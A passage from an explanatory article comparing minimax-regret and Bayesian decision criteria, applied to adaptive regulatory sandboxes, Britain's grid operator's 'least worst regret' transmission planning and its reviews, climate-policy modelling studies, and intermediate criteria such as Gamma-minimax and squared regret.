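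The proposed solution is a moving limit called an adaptive sandbox. Up to the limit, the regulator neither taxes nor subsidizes further steps. The firm is less cautious than the regulator, so any news bad enough to stop the firm would also stop the regulator. At the limit, the firm must stop, however confident it is. The regulator raises or lowers the limit as its own information improves or worsens. In the example, the limit would be one step until the regulator was 80% confident based on its own evidence.

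Infinitely many other schemes give the same guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend the sandbox because, whatever the firm learns, it does at least as well as any other such scheme that doesn't switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding progress. It also avoids the problem of the student who abandoned the plan, because if the firm stops before reaching the limit, the regulator can infer that its own preferred stopping point has already passed and has no reason to offer easier terms to keep the firm going. Of the schemes with the best guarantee, only the sandbox works without a binding commitment.

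That guarantee concerns payoff, not regret. The regulator takes the worst case over what the firm might learn, and possibly also over what it might want, but uses an ordinary prior for whether the technology is dangerous. Because of that prior, the criterion doesn't automatically lead to a ban, whereas maximin payoff did in the product example. When the limit stops a firm that has excellent private evidence of safety, the criterion doesn't compare the result with what the regulator could have achieved with the same evidence. A regulator who minimized maximum regret would make that comparison and might set a different limit.

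Regulators already use schemes of this general kind. By 2020, more than 50 jurisdictions had sandboxes for new financial technologies, and the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required member states to set up AI sandboxes by August 2026. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model offers a reason for such limits, but a regulator still needs the prior to set one. They cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of the extreme risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100, and regulators who held those two estimates would set very different limits.

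## What happened when Britain's grid planners used minimax regret?

By 2016, the company that operated Britain's electricity grid, then part of National Grid, was using minimax regret to recommend which transmission projects should go ahead. It called the criterion *least worst regret* and revised its recommendations each year as it learned more. Its successor, a public body called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), commissioned a search for a replacement for the criterion.

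### How the yearly regret table worked

When a power line can't carry all the electricity that generators want to send along it, the operator pays some generators to produce less and others, beyond the bottleneck, to produce more. A new line reduces these payments, known as constraint costs. But a line often takes longer to build than the power stations that would use it, so planners have to start spending before they know where the power will come from.

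The states in this problem were four scenarios for Britain's energy future, which the operator built by varying the country's prosperity and its ambition to cut emissions. The greenest, Gone Green, was the only one that met the 2050 target for carbon emissions. A policy was a decision, for each important project, to proceed or to wait a year. NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, which the operator wrote in 2017 under its old name, sets out the steps:

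1. For each scenario, find the set of projects and completion dates with the highest net present value, meaning benefits minus costs over the projects' lives, discounted to today.
2. Pick out the "critical" projects, which at least one scenario needs by the earliest date they could be ready.
3. For every combination of proceeding with some critical projects and delaying the rest, calculate the total cost in each scenario. Assume that a delayed project that is needed at once arrives one year late.
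4. Turn the costs into regrets and choose the combination with the smallest maximum regret.

The next year the operator updated its scenarios and started again. Mancarella, Püschel-Løvengreen and colleagues (2020) describe the 2019–20 round in *Study of advanced modelling for network planning under uncertainty*. That round began with nearly 200 proposed projects, and eight people spent about four weeks looking for promising sets of them, largely by trial and error.

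The operator illustrated the last step with four strategies. Each cell below gives a strategy's net present value, with its regret in brackets.

| | Gone Green | Consumer Power | Slow Progression | No Progression | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 17 (1) | 22 (10) | 20 (10) | 20 (0) | 10 |
| Strategy 2 | 18 (0) | 27 (5) | 30 (0) | 13 (7) | 7 |
| Strategy 3 | 15 (3) | 32 (0) | 25 (5) | 18 (2) | 5 |
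| Strategy 4 | 10 (8) | 15 (17) | 16 (14) | 20 (0) | 17 |

Strategy 3 has the smallest maximum regret, although it is best in only one scenario. A Bayesian who thought the four scenarios equally likely would also choose it, because its average value is 22.5, slightly above Strategy 2's 22.

The operator assumed that within a year it would largely know which scenario was coming true, so proceeding with an unnecessary project could waste no more than the next year's spending. The operator admitted that this biased the process toward starting projects and against finishing them. Suppose a transmission line is needed in only one scenario. Design work would cost £2 million next year, and a year's delay would cost £20 million in constraint payments if that scenario came true. The project proceeds under the rule, because the maximum regret is £2 million for going ahead and £20 million for waiting.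 Some years later, the next year's construction would cost £300 million, and a year's delay would cost £100 million. The project is then delayed under the same rule, even though customers have already paid for the design.

The operator pointed out that any criterion applied to a one-year table would tend to approve early work and delay construction. A Bayesian would proceed with the design if the line had more than a 9% chance of being needed, and with construction only if the chance was above 75%. Under least worst regret, though, a single scenario that doesn't need the line can delay construction, however unlikely that scenario is. The operator saw an advantage in approving early work readily, because this kept rival projects available at low cost until planners knew more. It also conceded that approving early work and then delaying the rest could confuse developers.

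The recommendations went to the companies that own the lines. They concerned billions of pounds of investment, according to *Study of Advanced Modelling for Network Planning Under Uncertainty* (2022) by National Grid ESO, the grid operator now called NESO. There is little evidence on whether the method made the grid cheaper. The published reviews mostly examine its logic and try it on examples, without tracing particular lines that it brought forward or delayed.

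### Ofgem's worry about Gone Green

In September 2016 Ofgem asked the operator to review its method. Ofgem feared that combining Gone Green with least worst regret would produce "false positives", meaning lines that the operator recommended too early or that would get little use.

The fear comes from the difference in cost between building too little and building too much. Constraint payments probably rise at an increasing rate as lines become more congested, so the regret from building too little has no obvious ceiling in the most congested scenario. The regret from building too much can't exceed the money spent. If the most congested scenario is far from the rest, the rule will lead planners to spend money guarding against it, however unlikely it is.

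The operator accepted that this could happen but kept both the criterion and the scenario. It argued that Gone Green was credible because it was the only scenario that met the 2050 target. It objected to the main alternative, weighting the scenarios by probability and maximizing expected value, for three reasons. Even honest people in the industry would disagree about the weights, since a gas shipper would probably think a low-carbon future less likely than an offshore wind developer would. Changing one weight could change the recommendation, and it would be hard to tell whether someone had done so on purpose. The operator would also have to assign probabilities to policies that ministers had not yet decided.

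The operator considered scaling down the regrets in the extreme scenarios but rejected the idea as ad hoc. If planners scale down both extremes by the same amount, the balance between them doesn't change, so the answer doesn't either. If they scale them down far enough, the next most extreme scenarios determine the answer instead.

Instead it added two safeguards. The first was to calculate the probability that would justify each recommendation. In the operator's example, option 1 is worth 2 in scenario A and 4 in scenario B, while option 2 is worth 5 and 3. Least worst regret selects option 2, whose maximum regret is 1, compared with 3 for option 1. If p is the probability of scenario A, option 2 also has the higher expected value when

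5p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 2p + 4(1 − p),

which means that p is at least 1/4. If planners think scenario A less likely than that, they have reason to challenge the recommendation.

The second safeguard was a committee of the operator's own experts, which would vote on doubtful cases with a non-voting Ofgem representative present. Its members were to recommend whatever they believed best for consumers "on the balance of probabilities". This meant judging whether a probability was above or below a threshold, although the operator had declined to publish probabilities.

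The method still had advantages for planners. Anyone could check the regret table by subtraction, and the operator could repeat the procedure every year for the whole country without having to publish odds on government policy. But Ofgem's objection to Gone Green was still in effect an argument about probability, that the scenario was too unlikely to have so much influence.

### The Melbourne study and weighted regret

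Ofgem raised the treatment of uncertainty again when it approved the operator's methodology for 2019–20, and the operator commissioned a review from the University of Melbourne. Mancarella and colleagues judged the method to be "at the forefront of the state of the art". None of the foreign system operators they surveyed seemed to assign probabilities to scenarios. It was also unclear how those operators combined the results for different scenarios into one decision, so the praise was partly for having an explicit rule.

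They also thought the criterion suited a planner who wanted to avoid large mistakes, but they disputed that it needs no probabilities. Multiplying every regret by the same number doesn't change which option is chosen, so the unweighted rule chooses the same option as a rule with equal weights. They concluded that least worst regret treats all scenarios as equally likely.

Their test case, a small network with three lines and three levels of demand, shows that this is true only in a limited sense. The table gives the regrets in dollars per day, leaving out two strategies for the first line whose maximum regrets are above 6,000. The last column is the simple average, which a Bayesian with equal probabilities would minimize.

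| Regret | High demand | Medium | Low | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 5,653 | 1,834 | 1,258 | 5,653 | 2,915 |
| Line 2, full expansion | 0 | 296 | 2,630 | 2,630 | 976 |
| Line 3, full expansion | 0 | 2,279 | 430 | 2,279 | 903 |
| Line 2, half expansion | 1,653 | 0 | 1,938 | 1,938 | 1,197 |
| Line 3, half expansion | 1,653 | 1,586 | 394 | 1,653 | 1,211 |

A planner using least worst regret expands line 3 by half, while a Bayesian planner with equal probabilities expands it fully. Equal weights therefore don't make a minimax-regret planner act like that Bayesian.

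Mancarella and colleagues proposed that the operator make the weights explicit, in a version they called *least worst weighted regret*. It gives each scenario j a weight w(j), multiplies the regrets in that scenario by the weight, and picks the option x for which

the largest w(j) R(x, j) over all scenarios

is smallest. In the operator's table of four strategies, suppose planners consider Consumer Power and No Progression half as likely as the other two scenarios. Strategy 2's largest weighted regret falls from 7 to 3.5. Strategy 3's stays at 5, because it comes from Slow Progression, and the choice switches to Strategy 2.

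The team recommended trying many sets of weights and mapping which option is best under each. In the three-line network, expanding line 2 by half is best under both weighted regret and expected cost as long as the weight is at most 15% on high demand and at most 35% on low demand. A planner who is fairly sure of medium demand can therefore choose that option without fixing exact weights or choosing between the two criteria.

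The second part of the study found that planners had already fixed many decisions separately for each scenario before they compared regrets, so the comparison might capture very little of the value of projects that they could adapt later.

National Grid ESO tried weighted regret in its 2020–21 assessment and reported in 2022 that it had adopted the technique and built a software tool for it. But a 2025 review for NESO still described plain least worst regret as the tool in use and the weighted version as a proposal, so weighted regret seems to have served mainly as a check.

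### The report that Ofgem published in 2020

Later in 2020 Ofgem published much less favorable advice, *Decision making for future energy systems*, in which Dent, French and Zachary wrote that they were "very uncomfortable" with the view that least worst regret is objective. The analysts who choose the few scenarios that determine the result may be far removed from the people responsible for the decision, and might add a scenario simply to fill out the range. If the deciding scenarios are too optimistic or too pessimistic, the chosen plan may do badly in practice.

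They objected even more to relying on four scenarios, which they thought "quite inadequate" for decisions about transmission lines that last 40 years or more. The scenarios also served the planning needs of National Grid and the rest of the industry, so they might miss uncertainties that matter to the public.

Dent and colleagues suggested a core set of scenarios that all meet the legal carbon targets, and a larger set of rough, unlikely ones for testing whether a plan still works when things go wrong. This would have changed the argument about Gone Green, the scenario that met the carbon target. In 2016 it looked like the troublesome extreme, but under this proposal every core scenario would have to meet the target.

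They did not want a single set of probabilities either. Scenarios overlap and leave out many possible futures, so assigning probabilities to them might be "conceptually impossible". They instead wanted decision-makers to have interactive tools for trying different probabilities and seeing when the best decision changes.

### The 2025 recommendation

NESO now has to draw up a Centralised Strategic Network Plan, a long-term plan for gas and hydrogen as well as electricity. Before choosing a method for it, NESO commissioned a review from Frazer-Nash Consultancy and the University of Edinburgh. Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, scored four shortlisted methods against criteria such as how easy each is to explain. Robust Bayesian analysis, which checks whether a decision stays good under many different priors, came first, and least worst regret came second. The ranking alone is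 modest evidence, because the weights given to the criteria drew on a staff workshop and a survey with seven replies.

The review also gives the most direct comparison of the two methods. It uses anonymized figures from a past assessment with four scenarios and five possible projects, A to E, which can be combined in 32 ways. For the Bayesian analysis, Palmer and colleagues tried probabilities from 0 to 1 for each scenario and recorded which combination of projects had the lowest expected cost each time.

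Least worst regret selected all five projects, with a maximum regret of £1.5 million. The Bayesian analysis also favored building all five, which was the best option in 99.4% of the trials. To make the test harder, Palmer and colleagues then added £10 million to the cost of building all five in one scenario, a rise of 0.04%. Both methods switched to building A, B, C and E, but in the Bayesian analysis that option was best in only 57% of the trials.

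| Expected regret, £ million | Lowest | Most likely | Highest | Share of trials in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original data* | | | | |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.01 | 0.42 | 1.44 | 99.4% |
| A, B, C | 0.04 | 4.46 | 16.54 | 0.6% |
| *With £10 million added* | | | | |
| A, B, C, E | 0.08 | 2.55 | 8.05 | 57% |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.04 | 2.93 | 9.76 | 42% |
| A, B, C | 0.02 | 4.64 | 16.05 | 1% |

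The two methods therefore led to the same choice in both tests, but they give the planner different additional information. In the original data, the second-best option beats building all five projects only when one particular scenario has a probability below 10%, and even then by at most £50,000. With the extra £10 million, the options are close, and the best choice depends mainly on the probability of the scenario whose cost changed. If planners give that scenario a probability of at least 40%, the four-project option is best in 84% of trials.

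The agreement is not very surprising. An option's expected regret is highest when all the probability is on its worst scenario, and it then equals the option's maximum regret. The "highest" column therefore approximates the maximum regrets that the least worst regret method compares, and in both tests the winning option has the lowest figure in that column.

In the last column, which Palmer and colleagues call "confidence", 57% is the share of the tested priors under which the four projects are best on average, not the chance that they will turn out best. This share depends on which priors the analysts test and how often. Palmer and colleagues say that analysts must state those choices before they begin.

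Since the data show no case where least worst regret chose worse, the argument for replacing it rests mostly on theory. The Edinburgh members of the team, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), make that argument in a separate note in *CSNP*. They call the objectivity of least worst regret "illusory" and cite Savage's theorem in favor of using probabilities. They warn that interested parties could steer the result by proposing a suitably designed option, which Zachary had helped to prove was possible. They also see no good way to extend regret to a series of decisions over time, as the operator had been doing.

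They reject weighted regret too, because they can't interpret its weights as probabilities. The operator's four strategies illustrate the problem. Suppose planners think all four scenarios are equally likely, but split Consumer Power and No Progression into versions with cold and mild winters, and each strategy has the same value in both versions as in the original. Each new version gets a weight of 1/8 where the original had 1/4, and the weighted rule switches from Strategy 3 to Strategy 2, even though only the description of the scenarios has changed. A Bayesian would stay with Strategy 3, because the probabilities of the two versions add up to the original 1/4. A planner using unweighted regret would also stay with Strategy 3.

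Dent and colleagues were more confident about using probabilities in 2025 than two of them had been in 2020. They wrote that planners understood the possible futures well enough to take an explicitly probabilistic approach, though they still insisted on testing many sets of probabilities.

In 2016 Ofgem worried that least worst regret would lead to unnecessary lines being built. Palmer and colleagues later made the opposite complaint, that the method was too cautious because reaching net zero requires investment ahead of demand. Both complaints can be right about a process that approves design work quickly but construction slowly.

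### What NESO has adopted

NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, the web page for the review, describes least worst regret as the method the operator has "historically used". It also gives a reason for moving on that has little to do with the theory. For the nearer term, NESO is replacing its range of scenarios with a single pathway that the country is supposed to follow. With only one scenario, least worst regret picks the best option for that pathway, as any other criterion would. In 2017 the operator had rejected planning around one central forecast because that would ignore the risk of being wrong. Unlike a forecast, a pathway is something the government can try to bring about, but the plan could still be wrong if the government fails.

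NESO has not yet used robust Bayesian analysis to decide a full national plan. It published its methodology for the new plan in April 2026, which Ofgem approved with conditions in *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology*. The first plan was due in December 2027, but Ofgem's *Direction to NESO on CSNP publication timing* moved the deadline to December 15, 2028. In the meantime, NESO has continued the yearly assessment as part of a transitional plan for the 2030s network, with publication moved from January to June 2026.

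## What do the two criteria recommend for cutting carbon emissions?

Climate policy is useful for comparing the two criteria because researchers have computed both on the same large set of states. A policy is a path of emission cuts over decades. Its payoff depends on what the cuts cost and how much damage from warming they prevent. Economists estimate both with integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. These models disagree, and Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, note that estimates of the long-run cost of large cuts vary by up to a factor of ten on some measures. The state is therefore which model is right. Each model has its own best path, and analysts can find the regret of that path by running it through all the other models.

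### A hundred versions of the world

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 states by combining published parts in every possible way:

- five standard projections of population, income and emissions
- two climate models
- two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, which allow emissions to go below zero from 2050 or only from 2100
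- five damage functions, which turn warming into economic losses.

In four of the damage functions, warming reduces output in the year it occurs. In the fifth, from a 2015 paper by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, warming slows economic growth, so losses build up over time.

For each state, Rennels and colleagues searched for the path with the highest welfare, defined as the sum over all years and people of the logarithm of consumption, discounted at 0.5% a year. Some numbers within each state are also uncertain, such as how strongly temperature responds to emissions. They had probability distributions for these, so they averaged over many random draws. They then ran each of the 100 paths through each of the 100 states and compared its welfare with that of the state's own best path, which gave 10,000 regrets.

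The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches zero emissions in 2050. About 80% of the paths on the list get there later, and 30% of all paths get there after 2100. Under the path with the smallest maximum regret, warming peaks at an average of 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels, with a range of 1.8°C to 2.6°C depending on the state. Across all 10,000 combinations, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

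Rennels and colleagues also picked the path with the smallest mean regret over the 100 states. This is Bayesian expected regret with a uniform prior, which gives each state a probability of 1/100. So the study compares the two criteria on the same payoffs and policies.

| Path | Chosen from | Zero emissions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest maximum regret | The 100 paths | 2050 | Below zero soon after |
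| Smallest mean regret | The 100 paths | 2050 | Below zero several decades later |
| Highest mean welfare | Any path | Nearly 30 years later | – |

The first two paths are almost the same until 2050, though cuts are slightly slower under mean regret. They differ mainly in how soon governments start removing more carbon dioxide than they emit.

Rennels and colleagues found the third path by maximizing average welfare over the 100 states, and they attribute its slower cuts to using expected welfare instead of regret. But minimizing mean regret and maximizing mean welfare are the same criterion, as the first section showed, so the second and third paths can't differ for that reason. The two paths were chosen from different sets of options. The second had to be one of the 100 paths that were each designed for a single state, while the third could take any shape, including a compromise that is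 not the best path in any state. Unless the numerical search went wrong, the third path has lower mean regret than the second.

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who could choose any path would therefore reach zero emissions around 2080. Nobody knows whether the same freedom would also slow the minimax-regret path, because Rennels and colleagues searched for it only among the 100 paths. The study shows that minimax regret favors fast cuts, but the thirty-year gap overstates the effect of the criterion itself.

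### Which mistake costs more

Minimax regret favors fast cuts in the study by Rennels and colleagues because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. They compared paths that emit about 500 billion tons of carbon more than the best path for the state of the world with paths that emit about 500 billion tons less. The average regret from emitting too much was about four times as high, and the maximum regret was about fifteen times as high.

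A simple example shows how this affects both criteria. Suppose the right cut in emissions lies somewhere between 40% and 100%. Each percentage point of cutting too little costs u, and each point of cutting too much costs o. As with the price cap, the maximum regret of a cut x is smallest when the two worst cases are equal:

u × (100 − x) = o × (x − 40).

Under minimax regret, x is 88% if each point of cutting too little costs four times as much as each point of cutting too much, and 52% if the reverse is true. A Bayesian who thinks every value between 40% and 100% equally likely gets the same equation for x, because one more point of cuts saves u with probability (100 − x)/60 and wastes o with probability (x − 40)/60. With a different prior, the two criteria can give different answers. In the first case, for example, a Bayesian who thought very large cuts were probably unnecessary would choose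 less than 88%.

Minimax regret recommends moderate cuts when cutting too little and cutting too much have similar regrets. Manski and colleagues described each of six climate models by its warming per trillion tons of carbon, which runs from 1.57°C to 2.44°C. They assumed that the costs of cuts and of warming both rise with the square of their size, and discounted future costs at 5% a year. Following the path for the least sensitive model when the most sensitive one is right has a regret of 0.066, and the opposite mistake has a regret of 0.049. Minimax regret selects the path for FIO, the third least sensitive model, which has a maximum regret of 0.021. (Their text gives 0.017, which is the largest regret when FIO is the true model, but the selected path is the same.) The FIO path also has the lowest average regret, 0.0092, so a Bayesian with equal weights would choose it too. A planner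 who prepared for the worst case would follow the path for the most sensitive model, which has a maximum regret of 0.049.

### Including a model in which emissions do no harm

Rezai and van der Ploeg (2017), in *Climate Policies under Climate Model Uncertainty*, tested what happens when the list includes climate deniers' view that burning fossil fuels does not warm the planet. They attached four climate modules to one model of the world economy. Three came from DICE, FUND and PAGE, the integrated assessment models that economists and governments use most. In the fourth, temperature stays constant whatever people emit. Each policy combines a carbon price with a subsidy for renewable energy. The table gives regrets in units of welfare.

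| Policy designed for | DICE is right | PAGE is right | FUND is right | No warming | Maximum regret | Maximum without "no warming" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE | 0 | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.042 |
| PAGE | 0.054 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.054 |
| FUND | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.039 |
| No warming | 0.616 | 0.185 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

Without the fourth module, minimax regret selects the FUND policy, which starts with a carbon price of $51 per ton of carbon. With it, minimax regret selects the PAGE policy, which starts at $47. The maximin planner chooses the DICE policy, which starts at $76, because DICE has the strongest warming. Minimax regret is less strict because it counts the cost of cutting emissions unnecessarily. It still never selects a carbon price of zero, because ignoring warming that turns out to be real costs more than twice as much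 as the most expensive unnecessary policy.

A Bayesian who weights the modules equally would choose the policy with the lowest row average. This is also the minimax-regret choice in both cases, though with all four modules the PAGE policy's average is only slightly lower than the FUND policy's (0.0468 against 0.0473). If the probability of no warming were above about 71%, and the rest were divided equally among DICE, PAGE and FUND, a Bayesian would give up carbon pricing. Below that, they would keep it.

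The PAGE policy's regret is 0.132 if there is no warming and at most 0.054 otherwise, so a slightly weaker policy would probably have a smaller maximum regret. Rezai and van der Ploeg, too, compared only policies that were best under one of the modules.

### The discount rate as an unknown

Most of the damage from today's emissions lies far in the future, so the answer depends heavily on the discount rate. A loss of $100 a century from now counts as about $37 today at 1% a year, and as 67 cents at 5%. A common formula for the rate is

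discount rate = ρ + η × g,

where ρ is how much less the planner values the welfare of later generations, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and g is the growth rate of consumption. Growth is a matter of fact, but ρ and η are ethical choices, and further research will not settle them. Rennels and colleagues fixed ρ at 0.5% and η at 1, and checked that higher values did not overturn their main result.

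DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, treated the discount rate as part of the unknown state of the world. They combined the six climate models with seven rates, from 1% to 7%, to get 42 states. They then compared the best path for each state, along with a policy of doing nothing. The minimax-regret path was one designed for a 2% rate under all nine combinations of cost and damage estimates they tried, and it kept peak warming below 2°C in seven of them.

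The reason is again that one mistake costs far more than the other. If the most sensitive climate model is right, following the path for 7% when the right rate is 1% has a regret of 4.66, while the opposite mistake has a regret of about 0.28. Under the central cost estimates, the two criteria choose different paths:

| Path designed for | Maximum regret | Average regret over the 42 states |
|---|---|---|
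| 2%, second most sensitive model (minimax regret) | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3%, most sensitive model (uniform prior) | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| No cuts | 44.2 | – |

A Bayesian planner with a uniform prior cuts emissions less than a minimax-regret planner, accepting a larger loss in the few states with a 1% rate in exchange for a smaller loss in the many states with higher rates.

DeCanio and colleagues regard minimax regret as a way to build consensus among people with different values, much as Savage suggested it for a group with different priors. But losses are harder to compare between people who use different discount rates. DeCanio and colleagues compare discounted totals, which are much larger at low rates because distant losses count for more. One could instead multiply each total by the discount rate, which gives the constant yearly loss with the same discounted value. This changes the minimax-regret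 path from one designed for a 2% discount rate to one designed for 3%. Neither scale is obviously fairer, and the choice affects how much people with low discount rates influence the result.

### What the answers owe to the models on the list

The range of discount rates matters as much as the scale. DeCanio and colleagues went no lower than 1% because their optimization problem has no solution at zero, although economists have debated a zero rate. If their lowest rate had been 2%, the minimax-regret path would have been the one designed for 3%. The Bayesian choice with equal weights would have shifted just as far, from the path for 3% to the path for 4%.

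Rennels and colleagues' result depends most on the damage function in which warming slows growth, since the largest regrets come from states of the world that include it. Applied over three centuries without a limit, this function gives cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia gains from warming of thousands of times their output. Rennels and colleagues therefore capped gains at 500% of a country's output, while losses cannot exceed 100%. The cap is sensible, but it makes the states with the most influence on the minimax-regret path depend partly on a number the modelers chose. Rezai and van der Ploeg's versions of PAGE and FUND predict less warming than DICE partly because they leave out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which the original versions treat separately.

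Duplicates on the list also affect the result under a uniform prior, but hardly under minimax regret, as in the example where the product regulator split the beneficial state in two. Two of Rennels and colleagues' five damage functions come from the same paper, so a uniform prior gives that paper 40% of the probability. Manski and colleagues point out that some climate models share computer code, and that the models in a typical comparison depend on which research teams chose to take part.

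All these studies fix a path at the start and never revise it. In practice, governments will learn about warming and the cost of clean energy, which makes the choice between the criteria less urgent. A government choosing between Rennels and colleagues' two 2050 paths could make nearly the same cuts until 2050 and decide later how quickly to take emissions below zero. A government free to choose any path would have to decide sooner, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior would cut more slowly even before 2050.

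## Which criteria lie between the two?

A regulator may know something about probabilities but not enough to state one prior. For example, it might believe that a firm's cost is probably high but be unsure how high. Several criteria use such partial knowledge, and the price cap example shows how they differ. In that example, the product is worth 1 and the firm's fixed cost c lies between 0 and 1. Under a cap of k, consumers get 1 − k if the firm produces and nothing if it stays out.

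### Regret over a set of priors

Suppose the regulator accepts several priors as reasonable but won't choose among them. As in Hayashi's model, it can pick the policy x for which

the largest Σ p(s) R(x, s) over all priors p in the set

is smallest. Statisticians call this Γ-minimax regret, where Γ is the set of priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) places the approach between Bayesian methods, which aim to work well on average, and minimax methods, which guard against the worst outcome "however unlikely".

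Suppose the price-cap regulator thinks the cost follows either F(c) = c^(1/2), which makes low costs likely, or F(c) = c^3, which makes high costs likely. The best caps for these priors are 1/3 and 3/4, respectively. The Γ-minimax-regret cap is 1/3. An informed regulator could get consumers 0.67 on average under c^(1/2) but only 0.25 under c^3. This gap is wide enough that expected regret is higher under c^(1/2) at every cap, so only that prior determines the choice.

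If the regulator instead maximizes the smaller of the two expected payoffs, it sets a cap of 3/4. The expected payoff is lower under c^3 at every cap, so this time only c^3 affects the choice.

A more balanced answer comes from comparing each cap with the best cap for each prior, rather than with the informed optimum. A cap of k then loses

0.385 − (1 − k)k^(1/2) if the prior is c^(1/2),

0.105 − (1 − k)k^3 if the prior is c^3.

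A cap of about 0.52 minimizes the larger of the two losses, and both losses are then about 0.038. This benchmark counts only the extra loss from using the wrong prior, which *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* calls "Bayes-optimal regret". Adding mixtures of the two priors to the set doesn't change the cap, because the loss under a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the two losses.

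With a single prior, all three calculations give the same cap. They differ with several priors because, as *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* points out, an informed decision maker's expected payoff varies across priors. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) describes another choice that matters only with several priors. A regulator can compare complete plans before seeing any data, or it can update every prior first and then compare expected regrets.

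The regulator also has to decide which priors belong in the set. One method, which Kitagawa and Martinalli apply to macroeconomic policy, uses a single prior for what the regulator can learn from the data and every possible prior for the rest. In a drug trial with dropouts, the regulator would state a prior for the recovery rate among the patients researchers followed, and allow any recovery rate among the dropouts. New data can correct a mistaken prior about the followed patients, but nothing in the trial could correct a mistaken guess about the dropouts, so the method doesn't rely on one.

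### Reporting how the choice varies

Robust Bayesian analysis, which Britain's grid operator plans to use, also starts with a set of priors. For each prior p, analysts find

x(p) = the policy with the smallest Σ p(s) R(x, s),

and then report how x(p) changes across the set and how much the other policies lose. In their 2025 note for the operator, Dent and colleagues count a decision as robust if it stays optimal, or close to optimal, as the assumptions vary. Those assumptions include the list of scenarios and the costs as well as the probabilities.

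Suppose the price-cap regulator is confident that costs follow F(c) = c^a with a between 2 and 4. The best cap then runs from 0.67 to 0.80, and a cap of 3/4 is never more than 0.008 worse than the best one, so the regulator doesn't need to settle the value of a. If a could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3, the best cap runs from 1/3 to 3/4, and any cap is at least 0.038 worse than the best one for some a in that range. The choice of prior then matters, and the regulator needs another criterion or better evidence to choose a cap.

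### One prior and a limit on the worst case

A regulator with a single prior that it only partly trusts can use the prior but limit the damage. It chooses the policy with the smallest

Σ p(s) R(x, s), among policies whose maximum regret is at most L.

Suppose the prior is c^3 and the regulator won't accept a maximum regret above 0.6. This limit rules out caps below 0.4 and above 0.6. The Bayesian cap of 3/4 is too high, so the regulator chooses the nearest allowed cap, 0.6, which has an expected regret of 0.164.

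| Limit on maximum regret | Cap | Expected regret if c^3 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.175 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.164 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.154 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.147 |
| None | 0.75 | 0.145 |

The first small step toward caution adds little expected regret. Lowering the limit from 0.75 to 0.70 adds less than 0.003, while lowering it from 0.55 to 0.50 adds 0.012.

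A regulator can also set a weight λ between 0, for the minimax-regret rule, and 1, for the Bayesian rule. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) does this to decide how strong a researcher's evidence has to be. The resulting rule gets at least a fraction λ of the Bayesian rule's improvement in average regret. The same is true of the price cap. A cap of 0.625, halfway between the minimax-regret cap of 1/2 and the Bayesian cap of 3/4, gets about two thirds of the improvement if the prior is right. Its maximum regret, 0.625, is also halfway between those of the two rules.

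### Weighting and squaring regrets

Weighted regret, which Britain's grid planners tried, picks the policy x that minimizes the largest value of w(s) R(x, s) across scenarios s. Dent and colleagues object that a scenario with a low enough weight drops out of the analysis. Suppose the price-cap regulator gives costs below 0.2 a weight of w and all other costs a weight of 1. As w falls from 1 to 2/3, the cap rises from 0.5 to 0.6. For any smaller w, the cap stays at 0.6, the level the regulator would choose if costs below 0.2 were impossible.

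Squaring is a different adjustment. The regulator minimizes

Σ p(s) R(x, s)²,

which equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of regret. Large regrets therefore count for more than their size. In the price-cap example with prior c^a, the best cap satisfies k/(1 − k) = √(a(a + 1)/2). This gives 0.71 for a = 3 and 0.38 for a = 1/2, both closer to 1/2 than the ordinary Bayesian caps of 0.75 and 0.33. Squaring protects against a large loss that the prior considers possible, but it still takes the prior at its word.

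Kitagawa and colleagues show how squaring regret changes a decision based on a trial. Suppose 199 patients try a treatment, and 100 do well while 99 do badly. The usual rule treats everyone, but would treat no one if one of the successes had been a failure. The rule that minimizes the largest average squared regret treats 54% of the population, and would treat 46% after the same change.

This stability comes with a higher average regret. In the paper's simulation, the true benefit is 1 and the planner sees one measurement with a standard error of 1. The usual rule, which treats everyone if the measurement is positive, has an average regret of 0.16 but a 16% chance of losing the whole benefit. The squared-regret rule has an average regret of 0.21 but only a 1.4% chance of losing more than 95% of the benefit.

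The next table compares the caps.

| Criterion | Cap, which is also the maximum regret | Expected regret if c^(1/2) is right | Expected regret if c^3 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0.50 | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| Smallest loss against each prior's best cap | 0.52 | 0.320 | 0.183 |
| Prior c^3, maximum regret at most 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.357 | 0.164 |
| Prior c^3, squared regret | 0.71 | 0.422 | 0.146 |
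| Prior c^3 alone | 0.75 | 0.450 | 0.145 |

### Procurement that must pass the worst case first

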